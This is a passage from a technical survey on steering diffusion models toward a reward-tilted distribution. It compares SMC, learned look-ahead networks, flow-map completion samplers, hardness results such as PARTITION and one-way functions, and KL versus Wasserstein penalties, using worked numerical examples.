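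| Best-of-N | 8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.276 |
| TRI-TSMC | two rounds of 4 | 0.979 | 0.601 | 0.270 |

Best-of-N beats FK steering on every score at both budgets. With few particles, copying those that score well early may help less than drawing more independent samples. TRI-TSMC has the highest target reward, but best-of-8 is better on both scores that TRI-TSMC did not optimise, by a wide margin on GenEval. The comparison also matches only the number of paths and leaves out the compute used to fit ψ.

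SMC did better on text. The base was a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many steps, and the main reward favoured text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability (low perplexity). With 48 paths each, best-of-N lowered perplexity from the base's 104.4 to 44.1, FK steering to 36.7 and TRI-TSMC to 29.8. TRI-TSMC also raised a grammar score to 0.727, against 0.393 for FK steering, but only TRI-TSMC's reward included that score. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.919 under the base to 0.831 with FK steering and 0.774 with TRI-TSMC.

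### Collapse to one candidate

*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that the concentration in the four-particle example is general. If one of K particles has the highest reward, and each particle's weight is exp(r/λ) times a factor that does not depend on λ, then the probability that all K survivors are copies of the best particle approaches one as λ approaches 0.

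For the proof, let W be the best particle's share of the weight. The ratio of any other particle's weight to the best one's is a constant times exp(−(r_best − r)/λ), which vanishes as λ shrinks, so W approaches one. On average, K(1 − W) survivors are not copies of the best particle, and the chance of at least one such survivor is at most that average. In the four-particle example at λ = 0.25, this bound is 7.3% and the exact chance is 7.1%.

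The result does not conflict with convergence to p*, which holds λ fixed as K increases, because here λ shrinks while K stays fixed. The proposition also covers only a single resampling step, after which noise can separate the copies, though only slightly if the step comes late in generation. When Zhai and colleagues replaced weak candidates with copies of better ones near the end of generation on FLUX.1-dev, each finished copy differed from its original by an average DreamSim distance of 0.195, compared with 0.663 between images from the unsteered model.

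They then measured diversity within batches from a single run. The reward was HPS v3 on FLUX.1-dev and ImageReward on the other two generators. Batches had 16 images on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and four on the other two. HPS v3 was the held-out check on Stable Diffusion v1.5. SatisDive is their own method.

| Method | FLUX.1-dev: reward | Diversity | SANA-1.6B: reward | Diversity | SD v1.5: held-out HPS v3 | Diversity |
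|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.65 | 0.663 | 0.91 | 0.706 | 5.74 | 0.89 |
| FK steering | 10.07 | 0.306 | 1.18 | 0.254 | 7.25 | 0.45 |
| DAS | 10.26 | 0.059 | 1.11 | 0.016 | −3.48 | 0.04 |
| SatisDive | 10.03 | 0.555 | 1.39 | 0.591 | 6.75 | 0.77 |

DAS returns nearly identical images here. Kim and colleagues found almost no loss of diversity, most likely because they compared images from separate runs. Someone who wants four different images can run DAS four times and keep one from each run, which takes four times the compute.

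The held-out score on Stable Diffusion v1.5 is harder to dismiss. DAS raised the ImageReward of the worst image in the batch from −1.19 to 1.20, but the held-out score, HPS v3, fell far below the base model's, which is reward over-optimisation. Zhai and colleagues used λ = 0.001 for DAS and the equivalent of 0.1 for FK steering, so the table compares the two algorithms at different targets. They say they followed DAS's recommended range for guidance strength, but Kim and colleagues never used ImageReward as the target reward. A small λ can also make p* itself a bad target, which adding particles would not fix.

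SatisDive does not target the tilt, but aims for a varied batch in which no image scores below a floor. It follows the gradients of two penalties, one for low rewards and one for similar images, and late in generation it replaces candidates unlikely to reach the floor with copies of better ones. For one image at a time, the ideal is the base distribution restricted to outputs that score at least the floor, which is the closest distribution to the base that meets this requirement. In the three-output model with a floor of 1, this gives (0, 0.667, 0.333), with an average reward of 1.333 and a divergence of 1.20 nats. The tilt with the same average reward is only 0.72 nats from the base, but it returns output 1, which is below the floor, about a fifth of the time.

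Zhai and colleagues prove that these restricted distributions achieve the best possible trade-off between guaranteed reward and diversity. The proof assumes a measure of diversity that depends only on which outputs are possible, not on how often they occur. DreamSim distance is not such a measure, so the evidence for SatisDive's practical advantage comes from the experiments.

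## Learning the look-ahead in advance

Gradient guidance and SMC both estimate the look-ahead function separately for every partial output, and many of their errors come from approximations that save compute on that estimate. A designer can instead train a network to estimate the function, leaving the base model and the steering unchanged. This is also amortisation, but only of the look-ahead estimate, not of the whole sampler.

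The network can learn h_t for one particular reward, or it can learn to draw completions from a partial output without using a reward. The two-token version of the three-output model, at λ = 1, shows how each approach differs from fine-tuning a whole sampler.

| Trained network | What it learns in the two-token model | After a change of reward or λ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sampler | Output probabilities 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373 | Train again |
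| Look-ahead function | h = 1 after A and 4.275 after B | Train again |
| Completion sampler | After B, output 2 with probability 2/3 and output 3 with probability 1/3 | Reuse |

Changing λ requires a new look-ahead function even if the reward stays the same. At λ = 0.5, the value after B is 23.1, while squaring the old value gives 18.3.

Errors in a fine-tuned sampler directly affect its outputs, whereas SMC with enough particles corrects for an inaccurate look-ahead network, provided that the final weights use the true exp(r/λ).

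### A look-ahead network for DNA and proteins

*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) trains a look-ahead function for models that start with every position masked and fill in the tokens over many steps. These models have no counterpart to Tweedie's formula. A reward model can score the average of several images, which is at least a blurred image, but the average of several DNA sequences is not a DNA sequence, because a position equally likely to hold A or G averages to half of each.

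The usual substitute is to draw M complete sequences at every step, score them all and average exp(r/λ). This is slow when the reward takes long to compute. One test uses DPLM-2, a model that generates a protein's amino-acid sequence and its three-dimensional structure together. The reward measures how closely the generated structure matches the one a separate folding model predicts from the sequence. Scoring one protein takes 1.36 seconds, while a pass through the generator takes 0.03 seconds.

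Contrastive Distribution Matching (CDM) trains a network ψ_t to replace this average. Let p_t be the distribution of the base model's partial outputs at time t. The correct distribution under the tilt is proportional to p_t(x) h_t(x), and we can call it p*_t. The network's version, p^ψ_t, is proportional to p_t(x) ψ_t(x). Training minimises KL(p*_t||p^ψ_t), averaged over t, and each update moves the network's weights in the direction

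E_{p*_t}[∇log ψ_t(x)] − E_{p^ψ_t}[∇log ψ_t(x)].

The first term raises ψ on partial outputs that lead to the target, and the second lowers it on those to which the network currently gives high probability. In the two-token model, suppose ψ is 1 after A and 3.79 after B. The network's distribution then gives B a probability of 0.619, compared with 0.647 under the target. Because of this difference of 0.028, training raises ψ after B until the two probabilities match. Matching them determines ψ only up to a constant factor at each time, but this factor cancels in the SMC weights.

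The first term needs samples from the target, which are what the sampler is meant to produce. CDM gets approximate ones by running the slow version of SMC during training. It then randomly masks tokens in each finished sequence to produce partial sequences for many times, much as RAM reuses its images by adding noise. The second term needs no reward evaluations. The network is a small addition to the base model's last layer and increases the time of each pass by between 0.4% and 4.6%.

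For DNA, the base model generates enhancers, the reward is their predicted activity, and λ = 0.2. A second, independently trained predictor provides the held-out score. The base model's average reward is 0.43.

| Look-ahead network | Reward, 4 particles | Reward, 8 particles | Reward, 16 particles | Held-out score, 16 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the base model's samples | 2.57 | 3.85 | 4.72 | 4.54 |
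| CDM | 4.25 | 5.07 | 5.56 | 5.81 |
| CDM, only top-scoring tenth of target samples | 4.07 | 4.79 | 4.90 | 4.97 |
| CDM, one-sixteenth of the target samples | 1.76 | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.58 |

The regression baseline fits ψ directly to the Monte Carlo average, but mostly on partial sequences that the tilted sampler would rarely visit. CDM does better at every particle count tested, and the held-out score also rises, so the gain does not come only from exploiting the first predictor. For proteins, the average mismatch between the two structures fell from 4.87 under the base to 1.82 with regression and 1.70 with CDM.

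The guarantee of convergence may mean little in practice. In the last row of the table, where there were too few training samples, going from 4 to 16 particles didn't help at all. A high reward is also weak evidence that the network has learned the correct h_t. Training only on the top-scoring tenth (third row) aims at the wrong distribution, yet the reward with four particles is almost as high as without this restriction. On a text task with a toxicity classifier as the reward, the two versions scored practically the same even with 16 particles (−0.239 and −0.229).

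Kim and colleagues also found that, at a similar reward and with equal compute at inference, CDM produced more varied text and proteins than a generator fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The two approaches can be combined by drawing SMC's proposals from the fine-tuned generator and correcting for them in the weights. Better proposals would help, since the effective number of particles never exceeded a quarter of the total on the toxicity task.

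The next table compares the compute used when the look-ahead is learned in advance with that used by SMC that estimates it by Monte Carlo. The last column gives the number of particles after which the compute saved in sampling exceeds the compute used for training.

| Task | Seconds per particle, Monte Carlo | Seconds per particle, CDM | Training hours | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 109.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 202 |
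| DNA | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1,716 |
| Toxic text | 1.9 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 56,727 |
| Chat model with 8 billion weights | 6.8 | 3.9 | 55.0 | 67,940 |

The protein figure looks excellent because it compares CDM with SMC, which few people would run at 109 seconds per particle. Best-of-N scores each protein only once, so by the same timings it takes about 2.0 seconds per protein, the same as CDM. CDM can therefore make up for its training time only by producing better particles. Kim and colleagues find that CDM beats best-of-N at equal inference time on all four tasks. That comparison leaves out the six hours of training, in which best-of-N could have produced about 10,600 more proteins.

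### Converting a reward model

Good reward models for clean images already exist, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* adapts them to partly denoised ones. It joins the early layers of a frozen image generator, which can process noisy images, to the later layers of a reward model. To choose where to join them, it tests many pairs of layers on 200 images and picks the pair for which a linear map best converts the generator's features into the reward model's. It then briefly trains the combined network to reproduce, from a noisy image, what the reward model computes from the clean one. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the procedure takes 7 to 10 GPU-hours at 512 × 512 pixels and 24 to 32 at 1,024 × 1,024.

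However, the training target is the average reward E[r] given the partial output, while exact steering needs λ log h_t. The paper uses the average because it made training more stable, and shows that the two quantities agree to leading order when rewards are small compared with λ. The first correction is the variance of the reward divided by 2λ. After token B, the average reward is 1.33 at every λ, while λ log h is 1.45 at λ = 1 and 1.89 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.1, a sampler that used the average would underestimate h by a factor of about 260.

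For gradient guidance, this means even a perfectly trained stitched model gives the same average push as one-sample guidance. It removes the noise from that estimate, but not the bias that Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated. The next table shows guidance with three rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using either Tweedie's prediction or the stitched model. Without guidance, ImageReward is 0.95.

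| Guiding reward | Its score, unguided | With Tweedie | With stitching | ImageReward, Tweedie | ImageReward, stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 0.283 | 0.335 | 0.348 | 0.96 | 1.22 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.31 | 5.73 | 5.87 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 28.86 | 33.01 | 33.12 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Stitching gives better scores throughout. It also cuts the time per image from about 53 seconds to about 15 and halves the peak memory, because the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole generator and image decoder. The time saved makes up for the training time after roughly a thousand images, if the timings come from the same kind of GPU. But guidance by CLIP still gives a much lower ImageReward score than the unguided model gets.

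The stitched model also speeds up FK steering by letting each particle try several candidate next steps and keep the most promising one. With HPS v2 as the reward and four particles, this raised the GenEval score from 0.62 to 0.69 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.66 to 0.68 on FLUX. Eight particles with six candidates each matched the reward of 14 ordinary particles with a third less compute. However, the weights do not correct for the choice among candidates, so adding particles no longer makes the distribution of outputs converge to p*.

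### Drawing varied completions

A completion sampler avoids committing to a reward. One candidate is a flow map, a network that takes any partial output directly to the end of its deterministic path under a flow model. Few-step generators often work this way. But a flow map always gives the same completion for a given partial output, so it can't supply the many completions that h_t averages over.

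The problem is worst at the start of sampling. Under the memoryless schedule, the starting noise is independent of the output, so the look-ahead should equal Z for every starting noise. In the three-output model at λ = 1, Z is 1.983, but a flow map sends each starting noise to a single output and so gives 1, 2.72 or 7.39.

Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *GLASS Flows*, get varied completions from an existing flow model without training anything. They treat the completion of x_t as a small generation problem of its own, with an inner time s that runs from 0 to 1. The inner process starts from fresh Gaussian noise, which supplies the variety, and then moves deterministically. In the simplest version, it works as follows:

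1. Treat x_t and the inner state y_s as two noisy measurements of the same finished output.
2. Combine them into one less noisy measurement, a weighted average that holds as much information about the output as the pair does.
3. Give this to the pretrained network at the matching time t*, where (t*/(1−t*))² = (t/(1−t))² + (s/(1−s))². The network predicts the average finished output, m.
4. Move y_s with velocity (m − y_s)/(1 − s).

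For example, at t = s = 0.5, the network receives 0.586 (x_t + y_s) at time 0.586. With a perfect network and many small steps, the completions have exactly the right distribution. The same construction can draw the next partial output instead of a finished one, so SMC can use random steps without the usual noisy sampler, which lowered image quality in Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' tests. Holderrieth and colleagues report that their random steps produce images about as good as those from deterministic steps, and that the method improves FK steering.

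Each completion still takes several network passes. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce one in a single pass. This network, a meta flow map, takes the partial output, its time and some fresh noise, and returns a finished output. Each partial output has its own flow from noise to its completions, and the same network has to learn the flow maps for all of them, so it may well have an amortisation gap.

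Potaptchik and colleagues turn the completions z_1, …, z_k into guidance in two ways. If the reward has a gradient, they use the plug-in estimate from the section on guidance. The other way needs only scores. For the linear path, it simplifies to the guided velocity

(Σ w_i z_i − x)/(1 − t), with w_i proportional to exp(r(z_i)/λ).

The sampler therefore heads for a weighted average of the possible endings. With one completion the reward drops out, as it does with REINFORCE.

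The version without gradients can provide guidance where the plug-in estimate provides none. With two narrow, equally likely modes at −1 and 1, and a reward that is flat within each mode but higher by λ on the right, plug-in guidance is zero everywhere. At the start of generation, the exact tilt gives a target of 0.462, while the weighted average of the completions gives an average target of 0 with one completion, 0.231 with two and 0.356 with four. Using too few completions makes this kind of guidance too weak, whereas it can make plug-in guidance too strong.

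Their main result is that one steered sample on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gets a higher reward than the best of 1,000 unsteered ones, for several reward functions and with a fraction of the compute. If no two images have the same reward, best-of-1,000 diverges from the base distribution by 5.9 nats. Best-of-N usually gets close to the highest reward possible for its divergence, so a sampler that beats it by a clear margin has probably moved further from the base. Comparing rewards does not show whether that sampler has moved to p*.

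*Diamond Maps* (2026) presents two methods, only one of which needs further training. That one, the Posterior version, learns to imitate GLASS Flows and, like a meta flow map, samples a completion in one step. The Weighted version reuses an ordinary flow map and varies the completions by adding noise back to the partial output before each jump. These completions don't automatically appear with the right frequencies. For example, adding noise all the way back to the start would make the completion independent of the partial output. The paper reports stronger reward alignment than best-of-N and ordinary guidance, and better scaling with compute, on tasks including text-to-image generation with FLUX and SANA-Sprint.

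### Correcting a deterministic look-ahead

A single completion can be enough if the sampler uses it only to set intermediate goals. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, call their method Flow Map Trajectory Tilting. Let X_t(x) be the output that an ordinary flow map reaches from x. The method aims at a series of distributions proportional to

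p_t(x) exp(t r(X_t(x))/λ).

At t = 0 this is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is p*. A noisy sampler follows the gradient of the exponent, but it has no time to settle at each stage and lags behind. Sabour and colleagues therefore give each path a weight whose logarithm is

(1/λ) ∫ r(X_s(x_s)) ds, from s = 0 to s = 1.

This is the average look-ahead reward over the run, divided by λ. The general formula for such weights also contains derivatives of the reward and the flow map. Here the derivatives cancel because every point on a deterministic path has the same endpoint, so X_s does not change along the base model's motion.

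Suppose λ = 1 and one path has a look-ahead reward of 1 throughout, while guidance steadily raises another's from 0 to 2. Both rewards average 1, so both paths get the same weight, e, even though the second ends with twice the reward. The guidance has already made the second path more common, and weighting it by its final reward would count the improvement twice. Without noise, this method applies no guidance, the look-ahead reward stays constant along each path, and the sampler reduces to soft best-of-n.

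With enough paths, the weighted outputs follow p*, even though X_t never estimates h_t. The cancellation requires a flow map that matches the base model's motion exactly. A learned map matches it only approximately, and running more paths doesn't remove the resulting error in the weights. CDM's final weights don't have this error because they contain only the true reward.

Sabour and colleagues also use the weights to search for high-scoring images rather than to sample from p*. With a vision-language model scoring the images, the search produced correct pictures of things the base model tends to get wrong, such as a clock showing 4:45. Fidelity to p* hardly matters here, since the user wants only one correct picture.

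### What the training saves

A guided sampler with 50 steps might draw four completions at each step. Generating all of these completions with the base model's remaining steps would take about 4,900 network passes. GLASS Flows with ten inner steps would take 2,000, and a one-step completion sampler would take 200. Sampling from the base model without guidance takes 50.

All three must still score 200 completions, and must also compute gradients if they use the plug-in estimate. With a reward as slow as the protein reward, scoring would take four and a half minutes per output. CDM scores each particle only once, at the end. A learned look-ahead function therefore suits a slow reward that many people will use, while a completion sampler suits fast rewards that keep changing.

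Neither kind makes a small λ safe, because even a perfect look-ahead only leads to p*, with whatever flaws the reward puts there.

A one-step network used as a completion sampler may also produce completions that are too similar. In the Gaussian example from the section on guidance, the exact push is proportional to 1/(λ + 2v), where v is the variance of the completions. If v = λ and the network produces only half that variance, the push is 50% too strong, and drawing more completions from the same network does not correct it. If the completions have no variance at all, the result is the same as one-sample guidance. In that example, one-sample guidance had a higher average reward than the exact tilt but lay much further from the base, so a comparison by reward alone would rank the faulty network above a perfect one.

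## Which tilted distributions can be sampled efficiently

Every practical sampler described so far either fails to sample from p* or needs much more computation as λ shrinks. Better engineering might change that, unless the sampling problem itself is hard. We can sometimes use complexity theory to find out, because it studies how the running time of any algorithm must grow with the size of the problem.

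### What an algorithm may use

In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, Moitra and colleagues study algorithms that can query the base model's score at any point and any noise level σ between 0 and 1. Noising turns an output X into √(1 − σ²) X + σZ, where Z is fresh Gaussian noise. The algorithms can also evaluate the reward and, for some results, its gradient. The analysis is for exact scores and base outputs that all lie within a known distance of the origin. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of dimensions d, that distance, and one over the permitted error.

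Sampling from the base is efficient in this sense. According to *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (2026), a standard sampler needs about d score queries in d dimensions, and every sampler needs at least about √d on some base distributions. FLUX's starting noise has 65,536 dimensions, so √d is 256, yet FLUX makes good images in 28 steps. This is consistent with the bound, which leaves out constant factors and concerns the hardest base distributions. The hardness results below are also about worst cases.

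### Linear rewards

If the reward is linear, r(x) = ⟨b, x⟩, the tilt is easy to sample for any base. Write v = b/λ, and let s_σ be the base score at noise level σ. Then the tilted distribution's score at x is

v/√(1 − σ²) + s_σ(x + σ²v/√(1 − σ²)).

A distribution tilted by a linear reward can be sampled efficiently because a Gaussian multiplied by the exponential of a linear function is a Gaussian with a shifted centre. The sampler runs as usual, but evaluates the base score at a shifted point and adds a constant. It needs no look-ahead estimate or particles, and it samples distant modes in the right proportions. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) remark that earlier researchers seem to have missed this simple result.

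The three-output model is an example if its outputs are the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, since each reward then equals the output's position. At λ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the sampler evaluates the base score at x + 0.707 and adds 1.414. At σ² = 0.99, it evaluates the base score at x + 9.9, although the noised outputs have a standard deviation of only about 1. This still works with an exact score, but a trained network's training data included practically no such inputs. Moitra and colleagues leave the effect of score errors as an open problem, because a network's errors are small on average only over the inputs the base model typically produces.

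### Convex rewards in a few directions

A convex function curves upwards, so it lies above all its tangents. Suppose the reward is r(x) = f(Ax), where A reduces x to k numbers and f is convex. Moitra and colleagues sample this tilt by combining linear tilts with rejection sampling. At λ = 1, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Cover the possible values of Ax with a grid of m points, and take the tangent ℓ_i to f at each one. If the grid is fine enough, the highest tangent is never more than 1 below f.
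2. Form the upper envelope G = 1 + log Σ exp(ℓ_i), which lies between f and f + 1 + log m.
3. Sample from the tilt by G. Since exp(G) is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, this tilt is a mixture of m linear tilts.
4. Accept the sample with probability exp(f − G), which corrects the envelope to f.

The mixture weights in the third step depend on averages of exp(ℓ_i) under the base distribution. Rare outputs can dominate these averages, so the algorithm increases each tilt in small steps, estimates the ratio of the averages at neighbouring steps, and multiplies the ratios.

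For one-dimensional x, the reward |x| needs only two tangents, x and −x. The sampler tilts the base by either exp(x) or exp(−x), choosing each with probability proportional to its normalising constant. It then draws x from the tilted base and accepts it with probability exp(|x|)/(exp(x) + exp(−x)), which is never below one half.

In general, if f changes by at most L per unit of distance and Ax stays within a distance R of the origin, the number of tangents is at most

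(1 + 4LR/λ)^k.

For LR = 10 and λ = 1, the limit is 41 tangents in one direction, 1,681 in two and about 10^16 in ten. With one direction, the sampler needs at most about 111 proposals per output on average, whereas rejection sampling from the base could need e²⁰, or about 485 million. Reducing λ to 0.1 raises the limit to 401 tangents in one direction and 160,801 in two. The running time is therefore exponential only in the number of directions, k, and for a fixed k it grows polynomially with 1/λ.

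The restriction to few directions is necessary. Moitra and colleagues show this by encoding a hard problem in a convex quadratic reward that uses all d directions. The problem is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The base distribution assigns each node to a group at random, and the reward is proportional to the number of links between the groups. The tilted distribution then puts at least 99% of its probability on the best divisions, so an efficient sampler would solve the problem efficiently.

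### A concave reward in one direction

The convexity of the reward matters even more. A sum of exponentials of linear functions is always convex, so it cannot approximate a reward that peaks in the middle. Moitra and colleagues prove that sampling with a concave quadratic reward can be intractable even when the reward depends on a single direction.

The proof uses another puzzle, called PARTITION, in which the task is to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For 3, 2 and 1, the answer is to put 3 on one side and the other two on the other. Let w be the list of d numbers, and let the base choose +1 or −1 for each number by a fair coin toss. The coins are independent, so the base scores are easy to compute. The reward at λ = 1 is

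r(x) = −(d + 5)⟨w, x⟩².

The reward is 0 for a correct division and at most −(d + 5) for any other. If the puzzle has an answer, it has at least two, since the sides can be swapped, and each has weight 1. There are fewer than 2^d wrong divisions, so their total weight is below 2^d e^(−(d+5)), which is less than 0.01. The tilt therefore gives correct divisions at least 99.5% of the probability, and one or two draws would normally solve the puzzle.

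An efficient sampler for all such rewards would imply that NP is contained in BPP, which few computer scientists believe. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer with access to random numbers can solve quickly, with a small chance of error. If BPP contained NP, every problem with quickly checkable answers would also be quick to solve, including most of the problems that keep encrypted messages secret.

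Moitra and colleagues point out a weakness in this theorem. PARTITION is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so the reward's coefficients must be exponentially large, which is equivalent to an exponentially small λ if we rescale the reward to an ordinary size. The theorem therefore does not exclude an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the coefficients. Their algorithm for convex quadratics in a few directions has such a running time, but they think an algorithm like this is unlikely to exist for the problem in the theorem.

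### Reconstructing an image from measurements

An earlier result avoids the huge coefficients but needs more directions. In posterior sampling, someone has noisy measurements y of an unknown image x and wants to draw images that fit both y and the base model. This is a tilt at λ = 1 with the concave reward −‖Ax − y‖²/(2β²), where β is the noise level. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some base distributions no algorithm can do this in polynomial time, if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them.

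Their base distribution generates a random string together with its scrambled version, the output of a one-way function. The pair is easy to generate because the string is drawn first and then scrambled. If the measurement reveals only the scrambled version, sampling the string requires inverting the function. The hard part of the proof was making the base's scores easy to compute at every noise level. Gupta and colleagues did this by encoding the scrambled version in a fine pattern that moderate noise erases.

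Under the stronger assumption that reversing some one-way function takes exponential time, rejection sampling is close to the best possible method for these cases. Sequential Monte Carlo is also inefficient in the hard cases, where Gupta and colleagues show that no polynomial number of particles is enough.

Many concave rewards are nevertheless easy. Bruna and Han (2024), in *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport*, give a simpler proof of hardness and also list three easy cases. A very weak tilt barely changes the base, a tilt that is strong in every direction leaves a single peak, and a tilt that is equally strong in all directions is ordinary denoising. The third case covers r(x) = −‖x − a‖², the reward that Dandapanthula and Boffi used to calculate the bias of guidance. The factor exp(r/λ) is then the likelihood of seeing a as a noisy copy of x with noise variance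 λ/2. To sample p* for any base, we can start the memoryless sampler at the point ta, at the time t when

(1 − t)/t = √(λ/2),

and let it finish without guidance. At λ = 1, this is t = 0.586.

*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee. Its method samples correctly within each small neighbourhood in polynomial time, but cannot give the neighbourhoods the right relative weights. Plug-in guidance has similar trouble with distant modes. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) gives a full guarantee, but Moitra and colleagues note that it requires the base distribution to be locally log-concave, which roughly means that the base has a single peak in each relevant region.

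### What hardness means for a trained sampler

Training does not avoid these results, because training a network and then sampling from it is itself an algorithm. If both steps were fast and the samples accurate, this algorithm would solve the hard cases. In those cases, therefore, either training takes more than polynomial time or the trained sampler has a substantial approximation error. For PARTITION, an error of 0.1 nats would still leave at least 93% of the samples correct, so in the second case the error must be larger than 0.1 nats.

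Long training can help with one fixed puzzle, since a small network can store the answer once somebody has found it. It may not help a network that takes the measurements as a prompt. If the one-way function is secure even against attackers with unlimited time to prepare, as cryptographers often assume, no polynomial-size network can sample accurately for most prompts, and approximation error remains however long the training lasts.

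None of this shows that sampling will fail for a particular image model. Gupta and colleagues describe their base distribution as not very "nice", and photographs do not normally contain encrypted strings as it does. They also observe that people use approximate posterior samplers every day with decent results. However, the positive results are not known to apply to learned rewards such as ImageReward, which nobody has shown to be convex or to depend on only a few directions of the image.

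### Moving outputs instead of reweighting them

Like DFR's penalties on output features, a Wasserstein penalty changes the target distribution, and here it also changes which rewards are tractable. The objective becomes

E_q[r] − λ W₂²(q, p)

where W₂² is the smallest average squared distance that outputs must move to turn p into q. The λ here is a price per unit of squared distance, so its values are not comparable with those of the KL weight. Moitra and colleagues show that the best q comes from drawing y from the base and moving it to

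T(y) = the x that maximises r(x) − λ‖x − y‖².

Each point can choose its destination separately, because the penalty does not restrict how many points end up in the same place.

In their example, the base is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². With the KL penalty at λ = 1, the optimum mostly reweights the two modes. With the Wasserstein penalty at λ = 0.15, it moves each point y to 1 + y/2. The formulas give these results:

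| | Base | KL optimum | Wasserstein optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of the modes | −2 and 2 | −1.49 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Share of each mode | 50% and 50% | 11% and 89% | 50% and 50% |
| Average reward | −1.27 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| Share of outputs between −0.7 and 0.7 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 48% |
| KL from base (nats) | 0 | 0.38 | 1.69 |

The two optima have similar rewards, but nearly half of the Wasserstein optimum's outputs fall in the gap between the two modes, where the base distribution rarely produces samples. If one mode were cats and the other dogs, the outputs in the gap might be neither.

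In return, concave rewards become tractable. If r is concave, r(x) − λ‖x − y‖² is also concave in x and has a single peak, which is easy to find by following the gradient. The sampler draws y from the base and then moves to that peak. The next table compares the two penalties.

| Reward | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Efficient | Efficient |
| Convex, k directions | Exponential only in k | Exponential only in k |
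| Convex quadratic, all directions | Can be hard | Can be hard |
| Concave quadratic, one direction | Can be hard, with huge coefficients | Efficient |

The Wasserstein result for k directions does not require convexity, but it guarantees only a nearly optimal objective value. The hardness proof for convex quadratics under Wasserstein uses a constraint on the distance rather than a penalty.

However, the Wasserstein sampler does not solve PARTITION. For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, suppose the base puts all three on the same side, so y = (1, 1, 1). With a very small λ, the sampler moves this to about (−0.29, 0.14, 0.57). The weighted sum is zero, but only because the sampler has put a fraction of each number on each side. The base cannot produce this output, so the KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein problem is easier partly because its answers need not be ones the base could produce.

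A drawback of the KL target is that it can change how probability is divided among modes. Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, illustrate this with two equally likely clusters in the plane, both centred on the horizontal axis, and the reward −x₂²/2, where x₂ is the height above the axis. If the clusters' variances are 0.1 and 1, the tilt at λ = 0.1 gives the narrower one 70% of the probability, however far apart they are. A Wasserstein penalty would flatten both clusters and keep their shares equal. Beyler and Bach instead keep Adjoint Matching's path penalty and make it larger at early times, when it is not yet settled which cluster a sample will end in. The sampler then no longer targets p*, but in their tests on Gaussian mixtures and handwritten digits it achieved a better trade-off between reward and balance among the modes.

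Image models already use a version of the Wasserstein penalty. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) uses the same velocity penalty as DPOK and Flow-GRPO, but to limit the Wasserstein distance. This works if the velocities do not change too steeply from point to point. The penalty controls the KL when the sampler adds noise and the Wasserstein distance when it does not.
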